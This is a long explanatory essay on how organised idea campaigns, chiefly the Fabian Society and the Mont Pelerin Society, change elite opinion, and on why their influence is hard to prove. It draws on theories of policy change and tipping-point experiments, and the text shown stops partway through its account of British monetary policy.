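# How long-running idea campaigns change what elites believe, and what this means for AI safety

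## What an idea campaign is and how its influence can be judged

An idea campaign is an organised effort, lasting years or decades, to change what influential people accept as true or reasonable. Its target is the elite consensus, the view that most people with authority over a subject (officials, judges, scholars, editors, executives) take for granted. The Fabian Society, a group of British socialists that began meeting in 1884, ran one. So did the free-market economists who gathered around Friedrich Hayek after the Second World War, and the American lawyers who began building the Federalist Society in 1982. Since about 2000, a network of researchers and donors has attempted something similar for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control.

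Governments or courts eventually did much of what several of these groups wanted. It is harder to tell whether the groups' work was the reason.

A lobbyist wants a particular decision, such as a vote, a licence or a clause in a bill, and usually wants it soon, while people running an idea campaign want officials to find a whole class of decisions sensible. They may have no bill to offer for years. Joseph Overton, a researcher at the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, made a similar distinction. As Brown recounts on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Overton saw little point in advocating policies that the public finds unacceptable, since almost no politician will support them. He thought think tanks should instead work on making the unthinkable discussable. Many organisations do both, so the distinction applies better to activities than to groups.

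Ideas also spread without anyone directing them. Handshaking, an age-old custom, suddenly became inappropriate when COVID-19 broke out, without any organised campaign against it. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* uses this example to argue that norms often change spontaneously. It adds that laws which seem to start a change are themselves products of attitudes that had already begun to shift. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives intention a larger role, arguing that much norm change is decentralised but that governments and coordinated groups cause some of it on purpose. Most real cases are probably mixtures, which makes it hard to assign credit.

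### Four accounts of how elite opinion moves

In the *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of recognised professionals who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Such a network gains influence when decision-makers face a problem they do not understand, such as a threat to the ozone layer, and ask experts to interpret it. Over time the experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their understanding of the problem becomes the standard one. Haas did not think this happened everywhere. One contributor to the issue, John Ikenberry, studied the economic settlement that Britain and the United States reached after the Second World War, and found that experts could agree only in areas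 removed from political conflict. Later research did little to establish how general the pattern is. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most of it consisted of single case studies of groups of scientists. Such studies cannot show how often a well-organised community of experts fails to gain influence.

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians think they can support without losing office. Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s, and colleagues, including Lehman, gave it the name. According to the Mackinac Center, politicians rarely move the window themselves, but follow as families, churches, schools, the media and think tanks slowly shift it. The Center's example is Prohibition, which was once federal law but which virtually no American politician now endorses. The Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* adds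 the example of tough penalties for drunk driving, which took decades of advocacy and are now law in all 50 states. The Center concedes that falsehoods, like facts, can move the window, as did the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The theory is thin because people usually locate the window by looking at what politicians already support, so it describes changes better than it predicts them. It also explains little about elites as such, whereas Hayek's theory gave intellectuals the leading role.

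John Kingdon, who interviewed officials and specialists in Washington in the late 1970s, described three mostly separate streams in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984): problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists refine among themselves, and politics, which includes elections, changes of personnel and the national mood. A policy window is the short period in which the streams join, often after a crisis or a change of government. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then try to attach a proposal they have carried for years to whatever problem has just become urgent. On this view, a campaign needs both long preparation and luck. Haas, who cited Kingdon's book among other studies of small networks of policy specialists, accepted that such networks bring new ideas to officials but complained that most of this literature was descriptive and did not show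 how much the networks changed outcomes.

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) attributes the sudden collapse of opinion that seemed solid to preference falsification. People often say in public something other than what they privately believe, because they expect a social cost for saying what they think. In Kuran's model, each person weighs two benefits of a public position: reputation, which grows with the number of people already on that side, and integrity, which shrinks as the position departs from the person's private belief. While open dissenters are few, the reputational benefit of conforming outweighs integrity for most people who privately disagree, so they keep quiet. Influential people count for more in the total (Kuran contrasts a lieutenant stationed in the capital with a peasant in an isolated region), so a small but well-placed share of the population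 can bring about a large change. Kuran built the model for revolutions, and his evidence comes from them. In September 1977, 16 months before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. As late as December 1978, the aides of Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Applying the model to professors or civil servants is an extension, since they risk embarrassment or a stalled career rather than prison. The model also takes private beliefs as given, so it explains when people speak up but not why they changed their minds.

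### A small example with ten people

Helbing's *Mentos Regimes* restates an example from Kuran. Ten people live under a government. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already oppose the government openly before that person will. A person with threshold 0 speaks out regardless, and a person with threshold 10 never does. The table gives Helbing's two cases, then a third that applies the same rule.

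| Thresholds of the ten people | Total fall in thresholds from the starting case | People openly opposed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | (starting case) | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 29 | 1 |

In the starting case, one person speaks out and nobody else is willing to be the second. But suppose one of the two people with threshold 2 has a bad encounter with an official, and that person's threshold drops to 1. That person now joins, which is enough for the other person with threshold 2 to join as well, and so on until nine people are speaking out. Open opposition has grown from a tenth of the population to nine tenths, although private opinion has barely changed.

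The bottom row shows the reverse. Seven people have become much readier to speak, and the thresholds have fallen by 29 points in total, yet an observer would still count only one dissenter. A network could work for twenty years to produce that fall without any visible result. If a scandal then lowers one more person's threshold by one point, all ten speak out and the scandal gets the credit. The network could equally have supplied only that last point and claim credit for the whole change.

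The four accounts are compatible, but they predict different sequences of events. If Haas's account fits a case, officials should have sought advice before they changed position, and the advisers' explanation of the problem should appear in official papers. If Overton's fits, opinion outside government should have moved before politicians did. If Kingdon's fits, a government should have adopted an old proposal soon after some new event. If Kuran's fits, the views people expressed in public should have shifted suddenly, and private letters, secret ballots or anonymous surveys should show that many had held the new view all along.

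### The tipping-point experiment

Threshold models raise the question of how large a determined minority has to be to change a convention. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* with 194 people recruited online, divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both partners typed a name for it at the same moment, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they didn't. Players saw only their own choice and their partner's, and did not know how many others were playing. Every group soon settled on one name.

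The researchers then introduced confederates, who pushed a different name and never gave way. In each of five trials, confederates made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of another. In all five groups with the smaller minorities, the largest of which was 21%, the old name held, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new one at the end. In all five groups with minorities of 25% to 31%, most of the ordinary players switched. In one trial, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

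The experiment was small, but its result was clear and fits Centola and colleagues' mathematical model, in which players choose whatever name has worked best in their recent encounters. The model's threshold is lower when players remember fewer than five past rounds. Centola and colleagues warned that 25% is not a universal value, and other estimates support this. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports findings from 3.5% to 40%, and *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) cites observations in which minorities of 0.3% set off substantial changes in language and society. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites earlier work showing that clustered networks, memory and reinforcement from several neighbours all affect whether a convention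 changes. These estimates differ more than a hundredfold, so no number from this literature can be applied directly to a parliament.

There are also reasons to doubt that a naming game bears on politics at all. Players had no attachment to the old name, no name was truer or better than another, and players were paid only for matching. A judge, by contrast, has to give up a belief to change position on competition law, perhaps one they have built a career on, and can instead keep disagreeing with colleagues indefinitely. Centola and colleagues acknowledged that such attachments create resistance. When they modelled players biased towards the old convention, the minority needed to be only slightly larger, but that result comes from simulation. The game also had no organised opposition, and its players had equal standing, as the theory under test required, while an idea campaign usually works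 through people with unusual standing. Most important, the game measured whether players used a new name, not whether they believed in it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a convention can look completely stable against a minority of one fifth and give way to one of a quarter.

### Why influence is hard to establish

Much of what is known about successful campaigns comes from people who took part in them. Members write the memoirs, staff keep the archives, and donors commission the anniversary volumes. Opponents' accounts correct for this less than one might expect. Opponents can find it more comfortable to have lost to a rich and cunning network than to a better argument, so they may agree with the participants that the network was powerful.

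Hindsight makes this worse. Kuran observed that once a revolution has brought hidden conflicts into the open, "almost any writer with a modicum of imagination" can explain why it had to happen. Tocqueville called the French Revolution inevitable while granting that it took the world by surprise. Records made at the time are often less tidy than these later explanations. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books on the archives of 1989, when the Soviet Politburo met on 9 November, the day the Berlin Wall came down, it heard a panicky report about secession in the Baltic republics and did not discuss Germany.

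Failed campaigns are easily forgotten, so studies of idea campaigns are prone to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. Suppose a hundred networks each promote an idea for twenty years, and five of the ideas become policy because circumstances happened to favour them. A historian who studies those five will find committed founders, patient donors, a journal and influential allies, and may well conclude that these produce success. But the other ninety-five networks had them too. The remedy is to compare the successes with failed campaigns that resembled them at the start, though these are hard to find.

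Wars, recessions and accidents also make a campaign's influence hard to judge. Haas noted that failed policies and crises lead officials to look for new information, so campaigns tend to succeed just when events have discredited the old view. Without the campaign, some other proposal would usually have replaced the old policy, and that proposal might have been much the same. The campaign may have affected only the date or wording of the reform, which is still influence, but less than the histories usually claim.

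Money raises a similar problem. Foundations prefer to back ideas that look promising, and an idea looks promising partly because influential people have begun to warm to it. If grants and acceptance rise together, the grants may have caused the acceptance, or the donors may have spotted a trend early. To judge which is more likely, it is important to know whether people the donors did not pay were already showing interest before the money came.

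Policy can change opinion as well. American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, which let researchers compare attitudes before and after. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* cites this study as evidence that legalisation itself changed attitudes. An elite consensus that forms after a law passes may therefore be an effect of the law, in which case a campaign that takes credit for the consensus is mistaken.

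### What would count as evidence

Haas called the methods for demonstrating influence "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the network's members and their beliefs, traces what they did, shows their effect on decision-makers at several points in time, identifies credible outcomes that the network prevented, and tests other explanations.

The main evidence that a campaign had influence is a dated chain of people and documents. A convincing chain might run from a pamphlet containing a specific proposal, to a civil servant who is known to have read it, to an internal memorandum that repeats its reasoning, to a statute with the same unusual provision. The more unusual the shared detail, the stronger the evidence, because two people are less likely to have come up with it independently. The chain breaks if the official's papers from before they read the pamphlet already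 contain the idea. It is also weak if the official had already decided and then sought an expert to justify the decision, which meeting lists and citations cannot rule out.

A comparison group gives more direct evidence of what would have happened without the campaign. The studies in Haas's volume compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and policymakers in one country at different times. If a reform came just as quickly where nobody campaigned for it, the campaign probably did little. But campaigners choose to work where they expect to be welcome, so the two groups of countries may have differed from the start.

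A change in the same person before and after exposure is stronger evidence still when it is compared with similar people who had no exposure, as in a study of American federal judges who attended a short course in economics. This removes most of the differences between people, though those who sign up for a course may already be leaning towards its conclusions. It also requires a record of what the person did or thought beforehand, and the public record may not show what politicians and officials believed. If Kuran is right, a minister who begins to praise an idea may have believed it for years, or may not believe it now. Diaries, private letters and anonymous surveys are better evidence where they exist, but they are sometimes kept secret. Communist Czechoslovakia polled its citizens, but according to a source cited in Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), every issue of the official bulletin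 on public opinion carried a reminder to researchers that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

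## The Fabian Society and the British welfare state

The Fabian Society began in London in January 1884 as a discussion group of civil servants, clerks and writers, who came to believe that Britain could reach socialism gradually, through Parliament and local councils. It took its name from Fabius, the Roman general who put off battle with Hannibal until the moment suited him. Over the next 65 years British governments introduced old-age pensions, national insurance and a national health service. They also abolished the Poor Law, under which local boards gave relief to destitute people, often only if they entered a workhouse. Admirers give the Society much of the credit for these reforms.

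Pease (1916), the Fabian Society's first historian, was more careful. He was a founder and had been its secretary for 25 years, and Sidney Webb and George Bernard Shaw, its best-known members, revised his text. *The History of the Fabian Society* is therefore an insider's account, but it includes a surprising number of disclaimers.

### How the Society worked

The Society had 40 members in 1885, about 150 at the end of 1889, 681 in 1894 and 730 in 1904. It then grew quickly around the Liberal and Labour victories of 1906, reaching 2,462 members in 1909 and a peak of 2,804 in 1913. A handful of friends did most of the important work. Webb and Sydney Olivier were colleagues at the Colonial Office, Shaw was a struggling writer, and Graham Wallas joined them in 1886. Annie Besant, already a famous orator, worked with them for five years and then left for Theosophy, a spiritual movement.

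In the year to March 1889, 31 Fabians reported giving 721 lectures, mostly at working men's political clubs in London. The Fabians also wrote tracts, with unusual care. Members could challenge any passage of a draft, and its author then had to defend, change or delete it. For *Facts for Socialists* (1887), Webb strung together quotations from respected economists and statisticians to argue that a small part of the population received most of the nation's wealth, so anyone who disputed the tract had to dispute those experts too. *Fabian Essays*, which seven members published in December 1889, sold its first thousand copies within a month and about 46,000 in English by 1916. Courtemanche's *On the Publication of Fabian Essays in Socialism, December 1889* describes the book as a surprise bestseller that set the Fabians apart from socialists who expected an insurrection.

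Beatrice Potter, who had helped Charles Booth map poverty in London, married Webb in 1892. Together they wrote long studies of trade unions, using statistics, local records and interviews. Their research gave the Society an authority that most socialist groups lacked, though its leaders' expertise did not stop several of them from supporting eugenics.

Money was short at first. The Society's income for the year to March 1886 was less than £36. Its most important donor was Henry Hutchinson, a retired magistrates' clerk in Derby, who paid for a lecture tour of Lancashire in 1890. When he died in 1894, he left between £9,000 and £10,000 to five trustees, including Webb and Pease, to spend within ten years. (Some later accounts put the bequest at £20,000, but the lower figure comes from Pease, who helped to administer it.) The trustees decided not to spend the money on running costs, since members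 would then have stopped paying for them. At Webb's initiative, they used part of it to start the London School of Economics (LSE) in 1895.

The London School of Economics is the clearest case of Fabian influence, because Sidney Webb controlled the money and someone else would probably have spent it differently. But it was never a Fabian college. Pease says the trustees kept no special control over it and wanted it to teach the best economics available, even if that discredited their own theories. The School later employed Friedrich Hayek, who admired the socialists' patience and wanted free-market economists to copy it.

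### Permeation

The Fabians' political method, which they called permeation, was to get existing parties and officials to adopt their policies rather than to build a rival party. *How To Increase The Impact Of The EA Community (II)*, an essay for effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good), quotes the Fabian Margaret Cole on the ideal form of this method. She described every cabinet minister, senior civil servant and bishop having an anonymous, well-trained Fabian at his elbow, but added that this never happened.

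In 1891 the National Liberal Federation adopted a list of reforms known as the Newcastle Programme. Webb had been pressing Liberal leaders for such a programme since 1888. According to a note that Shaw wrote for Pease's book, Webb also drafted it as a set of resolutions, which Shaw took to a Liberal association in St Pancras. Shaw had joined its executive by walking in and demanding a place. Fewer than twenty people came to the meeting. The Liberal candidate thought the resolutions looked complicated but agreed to second them. Shaw moved them without reading most of them out, and everyone voted in favour. That night a report that described the candidate's speech as admirable went to the *Star*, a newspaper friendly to the Fabians. Pease wrote that the aim was to make people want a programme of social reform and "to make it appear that they wanted it".

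Shaw told this story more than twenty years later and may have embellished it. It explains how some resolutions got into a newspaper, but not why the Federation adopted the programme. Pease thought nobody could any longer estimate how much the Society had contributed.

Another, better-documented episode took place on 29 April 1891, when the House of Commons debated a bill to let people with long leases buy the land under their houses. A few hours earlier, the Society had sent every member a leaflet arguing that the bill was futile. Several Liberals, including Richard Haldane and Edward Grey, opposed the bill, and it failed by 13 votes in a house of 354. The margin was small enough that the leaflet could have decided the vote. But Haldane had lectured to the Society on economic reform in 1888, and Pease does not show that Haldane or anyone else changed sides after reading the leaflet.

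The Fabians achieved more in London's local government. Besant and another member, Stewart Headlam, won seats on the London School Board in November 1888 and helped a trade unionist there to pass the first rule requiring contractors to pay fair wages. This was arguably the Society's first policy success, about five years after it began. In 1892 six members won seats on the London County Council, created only a few years before. One of them, Webb, chaired the Council's Technical Education Board for eight years, and that board did much to open secondary and university education to working people.

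Pease denied that the Fabians deserved the credit they often receive for municipal ownership of gas, water and trams. Birmingham and other cities had taken over such services before the Society existed, because it was convenient and profitable. He wondered whether Fabian advocacy had slowed the process in London by turning a business question into a fight over socialism. Pease had good reason to claim this success, so his denial deserves more weight than his claims of Fabian success.

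The Society's alliance with the Liberals broke down in November 1893, when Shaw and Webb published an article accusing the Liberal government of failing its own workers and urging trade unions to form a party, raise £30,000 and run fifty candidates. In 1900 the unions and socialist societies formed what became the Labour Party, and in 1906 it financed exactly fifty candidates, which Pease called a curious coincidence.

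### An education tract and an Education Act

The most direct link between a Fabian text and a national law is in education. In the 1890s, elected school boards ran some of England's elementary schools, and voluntary bodies, mostly churches, ran the rest. In May 1899 Webb proposed to the Society that local councils should take over education and that the school boards should be abolished. Wallas and Headlam, who both had experience of the London School Board, opposed him and lost. The Society approved a revised tract in December 1900, and Whitehall officials were so anxious to see it that they received proofs. In 1902 Arthur Balfour, a Conservative, carried an Education Act that abolished the boards outside London, and a second Act in 1903 did the same for London.

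The government had the idea before the tract appeared, so the tract's date, its readers inside the government and its similarity to the Act are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. In 1896 a Conservative minister introduced a bill to give county councils powers over education, then withdrew it. The Conservatives also wanted public money for church schools, which Webb's plan would have provided. And the Act went further than the tract, which had assumed that the school boards of the largest cities were too strong to abolish. The tract's most likely effect was to reassure officials, and perhaps some progressives, that a plan already under discussion was workable, which is some influence but much less than originating the plan.

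### The Minority Report and the Beveridge Report

The larger claim, that the Fabians designed the welfare state, rests mainly on the 1909 Minority Report on the Poor Law and the use that William Beveridge is supposed to have made of it in his 1942 report on social insurance. In 1886, Webb and Frank Podmore, another founder, had written a paper on unemployment for the Society. They recommended labour exchanges, technical education and state tobacco growing, and suggested that training in a new trade would often help an unemployed man more than relief work. Pease saw early forms of many of the Minority Report's ideas in this paper. But the Society declined to adopt it as a tract, and members had long forgotten it by 1909, so any continuity came through Webb himself.

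Balfour's government, not the Society, took the next step. It began to consider a commission on the Poor Law in December 1904, according to *The Poor Law Commission of 1905-09*, and appointed Beatrice Webb to it a year later. She disagreed with most of her colleagues, and in 1909 she and three other members signed a separate report. Sidney, who was not on the commission, wrote out the draft. The signatories wanted to break up the Poor Law and give its work to specialised public services, so that the sick, for example, would go to a health authority. Progressive Britain's *Still with us* (2008) summarises the report's principles: poverty has structural causes, prevention is better than relief, the state should do the preventing, and citizens owe this to each other as equals. Beatrice Webb described the purpose as a national minimum of civilised life, open to everyone.

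The Fabians then campaigned hard for the Minority Report, selling about 6,000 copies of a cheap edition. When a government lawyer threatened to stop the edition for breach of copyright, the Society used the threat as publicity. Beatrice Webb ran a separate national committee so that people who disliked socialism could support the report. But the government accepted neither the Minority Report nor the majority's, the Health Foundation notes. In 1911 it introduced compulsory national insurance, paid for partly by workers' contributions. The Society joined a campaign to defeat the bill. Pease thought this a mistake and wrote that the predictions of disaster had not come true. By the autumn of 1912 Beatrice Webb had concluded that her committee could not keep going on a large scale.

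Parliament eventually did much of what the Minority Report had asked. It transferred the Poor Law boards' work to county and city councils in 1929, under a Conservative government, and ended the Poor Law in 1948, under Labour. By then Beveridge's report had appeared, and many people see it as the link between the Minority Report and the welfare state. Wallis (2009), in *From the Workhouse to Welfare*, the Society's own centenary volume, presents the Minority Report as the first statement of the values on which the welfare state was built. Progressive Britain's *Centenary of the poor law minority report* (2009) goes further and traces Beveridge's central idea, the national minimum, to Beatrice Webb. Gregory, in *Poverty from Workhouse to the Welfare State*, also traces the foundations of the welfare state to her report.

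Beveridge himself supplied the best evidence for this view. A history blog of the LSE, the school he later ran, describes him as a researcher for the Minority Report and cites his statement that his own report grew out of what he had learned from the Webbs. Prospect calls him egotistical, so he was unlikely to give credit lightly. Still, he wrote this long afterwards, and most people who repeat it belong to institutions the Webbs founded or inspired. The Health Foundation describes a looser connection, in which he was a civil servant at the Board of Trade who knew the couple. His opinions also changed a great deal in the 33 years between the two reports. At times he favoured free markets, and he once spoke of the economic need for "the whip of starvation".

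The Minority Report and the Beveridge Report also proposed different systems. Beveridge's plan relied on contributory insurance, extending the 1911 system that the Fabians had tried to stop. He shared the Webbs' aim of a minimum below which nobody should fall, but that aim was common among reformers by 1942, so it is weak evidence that he took it from them. The Minority Report probably helped make the aim respectable.

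### Would it have happened anyway?

A review of Pease on the blog Slate Star Codex makes a broader case for the Society's influence, based on its *True Radical Programme* of 1887. The programme's demands included votes for women, salaries for members of Parliament, an eight-hour working day and nationalised railways. According to the review, the Fabians themselves considered these "totally insane fringe demands", and "they got them all", though it acknowledges that the Society may simply have backed causes that would have won anyway.

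*How To Increase The Impact Of The EA Community (II)* cites the same list as evidence of the Society's success. One reader objected that neither the achievement of a group's goals nor a list of eminent supporters shows that the group brought those goals about. The reader gave the example of PlayPumps, a charity that installed roundabouts to pump water in African villages, which had many eminent supporters but did not work. The author replied that the essay aimed to draw lessons rather than prove causation, and pointed to more specific evidence: the 1902 Education Act, the LSE and the Society's part in drafting the Labour Party's 1918 constitution.

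The reader was right about the list. The Chartists, a mass working-class movement, had demanded salaries for members of Parliament in 1838, and John Stuart Mill had proposed votes for women in the Commons in 1867. The Fabians did not get everything they wanted, either. Parliament limited miners' hours in 1908, but the demand for a general eight-hour law faded. Lists like this also tend to omit demands that failed, such as the nationalisation of land in the Society's 1884 manifesto. The author's reply was a better argument than the original essay. Of its three examples, the LSE is strong and the Education Act is doubtful. The third, the 1918 constitution that Webb helped to write, committed Labour to common ownership, but a party's constitution is not law.

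Historians have generally concluded that the Society had less influence than it claimed. McBriar (1962), in a detailed study of its role in English politics, and the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm, in his essay *The Fabians Reconsidered* (1964), both thought its influence had been exaggerated. Hobsbawm saw the Fabians as middle-class professionals outside the mainstream of the labour movement. The publisher's description of McBriar's book lists old-age pensions and Poor Law reform only among the Society's "indirect achievements".

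Trade unions have a stronger claim to the Labour Party than the Fabians do. They supplied most of its members and money, and many unions joined after a court ruled in 1901 that a union could be liable for an employer's losses in a strike. The Fabians had been slow to notice the unions. Pease admitted that *Fabian Essays* seemed to show no awareness of trade unionism, and he found no sign that the Society as a body took part in the great London dock strike of 1889.

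A Liberal government introduced the pensions of 1908 and the insurance of 1911. Its leading reformers, often called New Liberals, believed that people could not be free unless the state acted against poverty. Some had read Fabian tracts, and Pease made the narrow, plausible claim that one of Webb's articles had probably persuaded the government not to exclude paupers from pensions permanently. But David Lloyd George, who carried the insurance bill, modelled it on Germany's. Otto von Bismarck had introduced compulsory sickness insurance there in 1883, the year before the Fabian Society began, partly to draw workers away from socialism. If a conservative government could do this without Fabian persuasion, Britain would very likely have built some kind of welfare state without the Fabians.

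The two world wars probably determined when Britain got its welfare state. The First World War split the Liberals, and the vote was greatly extended after it. Together these changes made Labour a party of government. During the Second World War, the state rationed food, assigned workers to jobs and organised much of the hospital system, so the public had already seen officials do similar things when Beveridge's proposals appeared. Labour won the 1945 election under Clement Attlee, a Fabian, and put most of Beveridge's plan into law within three years.

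## The Mont Pelerin Society and the revival of free-market economics

The Mont Pelerin Society is an international association of economists, other scholars and journalists who favour free markets. It was founded in Switzerland in April 1947 by Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian who taught at the London School of Economics. Hayek believed that socialists had succeeded by winning over educated people long before they won over voters, and he wanted their opponents to do the same. Their prospects were poor, because most Western economists then followed John Maynard Keynes, who had argued that governments should manage spending and interest rates to prevent slumps. By the late 1980s British and American governments had cut income taxes, privatised or deregulated whole industries and put low inflation ahead of full employment. Both admirers and enemies of the Society give it much of the credit for this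 change. Historians often call the ideas behind it neoliberalism.

### Hayek's theory of intellectuals

Hayek's 1949 article *The Intellectuals and Socialism* is the nearest thing the Society had to a plan. Scholars and other original thinkers produce ideas, he wrote, but a much larger group of "secondhand dealers in ideas", whom he called intellectuals, passes them on. This group includes journalists, teachers, clergy, novelists and cartoonists, and also doctors and scientists when they talk about subjects other than their own. They hear of new ideas before their audience does and decide which ones reach it, though they need not be clever or know much about anything in particular. Hayek thought that politicians take up ideas last, and that once the more active intellectuals hold a set of beliefs, its general acceptance is "almost automatic and irresistible".

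Hayek argued that intellectuals cannot check technical details, so they judge a proposal by how well it fits their general picture of the world. Broad, even vague, ideas therefore spread most easily, and an expert who shows that a particular plan will fail persuades few of them. Hayek used economics as his example, believing that most economists had never favoured socialism or tariffs but that intellectuals had adopted the views of a minority. Haas's theory of epistemic communities holds that officials turn to recognised experts, whereas Hayek thought expert consensus has little influence if journalists and teachers dislike it.

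Hayek thought intellectuals were drawn to socialism by their discontent and by its vision of a future society, rather than by malice or self-interest. He argued that able people who were content with the existing order could go into business or government, while the discontented were drawn to teaching and writing. Socialists offered them a picture of a future society, while liberals, by which he meant supporters of limited government and free trade, had won their main demands in the nineteenth century and had been arguing about details ever since. Free-market economists who wanted to influence ministers had to seem practical, which discouraged the bold speculation that attracts the young. Hayek called for "a liberal Utopia" and for people willing to work towards it with little chance of early success, leaving practical compromises to politicians. He thought conservatives had wasted their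 effort trying to persuade individual voters.

His evidence was thin. He observed that socialist ideals had governed active intellectuals in Germany by about 1900, and in Britain and France by about the First World War, years before socialism came to dominate politics there. That order of events does not rule out a common cause. But the theory fit his own experience. *The Road to Serfdom*, his 1944 attack on economic planning, was a popular success. The Book-of-the-Month Club distributed 600,000 copies of a condensed version, and according to the Dallas Fed (1999), a branch of the American central bank, Hayek was for a time better known to the general public than Keynes. Academics nevertheless turned cool towards him, and in 1945 British voters elected a Labour government that carried out many of the policies he had condemned.

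### Meetings, posts and institutes

Histories of the Society often begin in August 1938, when the French philosopher Louis Rougier brought a group of liberals to Paris to discuss a book by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. Shearmur (2015), in *No ‘thought collective’*, doubts that this colloquium was much of a forerunner to the Society. Hayek had already suggested an international society of liberal economists to Lippmann in 1937, with a list of possible members, but Lippmann's reply ignored the list. Rougier was a better promoter, with wider political aims, and the Paris meeting served partly to launch the French translation of Lippmann's book. Rougier later compromised himself with a mission to Britain for the Vichy government, and after the war Hayek returned to his own plan.

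The 1947 meeting lasted ten days. Kramer's *Beyond Neoliberalism* counts 39 participants, while SourceWatch's *Mont Pelerin Society* gives 36 invited scholars. They included two young American economists, Milton Friedman and George Stigler, and the philosopher Karl Popper. The participants agreed on a one-page statement of aims, in which they warned that belief in private property and competitive markets was declining and proposed to answer with "intellectual argument". The Society would not support any party or run publicity campaigns.

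Donors influenced the Society from the start. The Volker Fund, a Kansas City charity, agreed to pay several Americans' fares across the Atlantic only if Hayek invited some additional guests. According to Shearmur, these guests were less academic and opposed almost all state intervention, and Hayek worried that people like them would dominate the American membership. The Fund also paid Hayek's salary when he moved to the University of Chicago in 1950. It also supported a study of free markets at Chicago's law school, and a movement that later trained American judges grew out of that study. Stigler returned to Chicago in 1958 to a chair endowed by a drugstore owner. But the university had hired Friedman, the most influential of them, in the ordinary way in 1946, before the Society existed.

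In Britain, Antony Fisher, a former air force pilot who had read the condensed *Road to Serfdom*, asked Hayek whether he should go into politics. Hayek told him to start a research institute instead. Fisher opened the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) in London in 1955 and paid for much of its early work with the fortune he was making from factory-farmed chickens. Ralph Harris and Arthur Seldon, who ran it, published short books by economists for students, teachers and journalists, the readers Hayek had in mind. In 1981 Fisher set up what is now the Atlas Network to help people start similar institutes elsewhere. It has nearly 600 affiliates. *The Mont Pelerin Society (MPS)*, a page on the campaigning website DeSmog, connects members of the Society with more than 100 organisations in Atlas's directory. This overlap shows shared membership, but not that one group directed the other.

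According to Kramer, the Volker Fund and its successors, such as the Earhart and Olin foundations, backed people rather than projects, gave them general support for years and did not ask for measurable results. This fit Hayek's theory. He had argued that owners and governing boards cannot make intellectuals write against their convictions, and that trying to do so may push them the other way. If so, a donor does better to find people who already share its views and fund their work.

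### Stagflation and the ideas "lying around"

For two decades all this had little visible effect on policy. In 1971 Richard Nixon, a Republican president, said he was now a Keynesian in economics and imposed controls on wages and prices.

The first clear success was the end of the US military draft. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman proposed replacing conscription with a volunteer army. Nixon promised during his 1968 campaign to end the draft, then put Friedman on the commission that worked out how. The draft ended in 1973, 26 years after the Society's first meeting. Saylor Academy's *Milton Friedman*, a teaching text, reports that he called his part in ending it his proudest accomplishment. The Vietnam War had made conscription so unpopular that some president would probably have ended it anyway, though perhaps later.

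In economics the opportunity came with stagflation, the combination of high inflation and high unemployment that spread through Western countries in the 1970s. Many Keynesians had thought that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting slightly higher inflation. In 1967 Friedman argued that this would work only until people noticed. If prices begin to rise by 5 per cent a year, employers at first find labour cheap and hire more workers. Once workers expect the 5 per cent, they ask for 5 per cent more pay, labour is no longer cheap, and unemployment returns to where it was. To keep it lower, the government needs inflation of 7 per cent, then 10, and so on. A few years later inflation and unemployment rose together, and British inflation reached 24 per cent in 1975.

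Friedman had published his prediction before the event, which probably did more for his standing among economists than funding could have. Edmund Phelps, another economist, had independently reached much the same conclusion, so the profession would have had the argument even without Friedman or the Society.

Friedman's account of his influence was fairly modest. In his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, quoted in an essay from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market body, he wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He saw the job of people like him as keeping alternatives alive until politicians needed one. This is close to Kingdon's account of policy windows. Friedman was also prepared for a long wait. In an essay that FEE published, he and his wife Rose described Britain's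 1846 repeal of its grain tariffs as the triumph of Adam Smith's ideas after a delay of 70 years.

The claim is hard to refute, because if an idea has not succeeded, one can always say that the right crisis has not yet come. It also does not explain why governments adopt one idea rather than another. In the 1970s the available ideas included wage controls, import controls and more state planning. The British and US governments tried wage controls first and turned to Friedman's remedy after those controls had failed.

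### How monetary targets reached the British government

Friedman believed that inflation comes from a money supply that grows faster than the economy, so he wanted central banks to commit to a steady rate of monetary growth. He and Anna Schwartz set out the historical evidence in *A Monetary History of the United States* in 1963, and in 1970 the IEA published his London lecture on the "counter-revolution" in monetary theory. Journalists then took up the argument, above all Samuel Brittan at the *Financial Times* and Peter Jay, the economics editor of *The Times*. The IEA also published a lecture that Jay gave in the same series in 1975.

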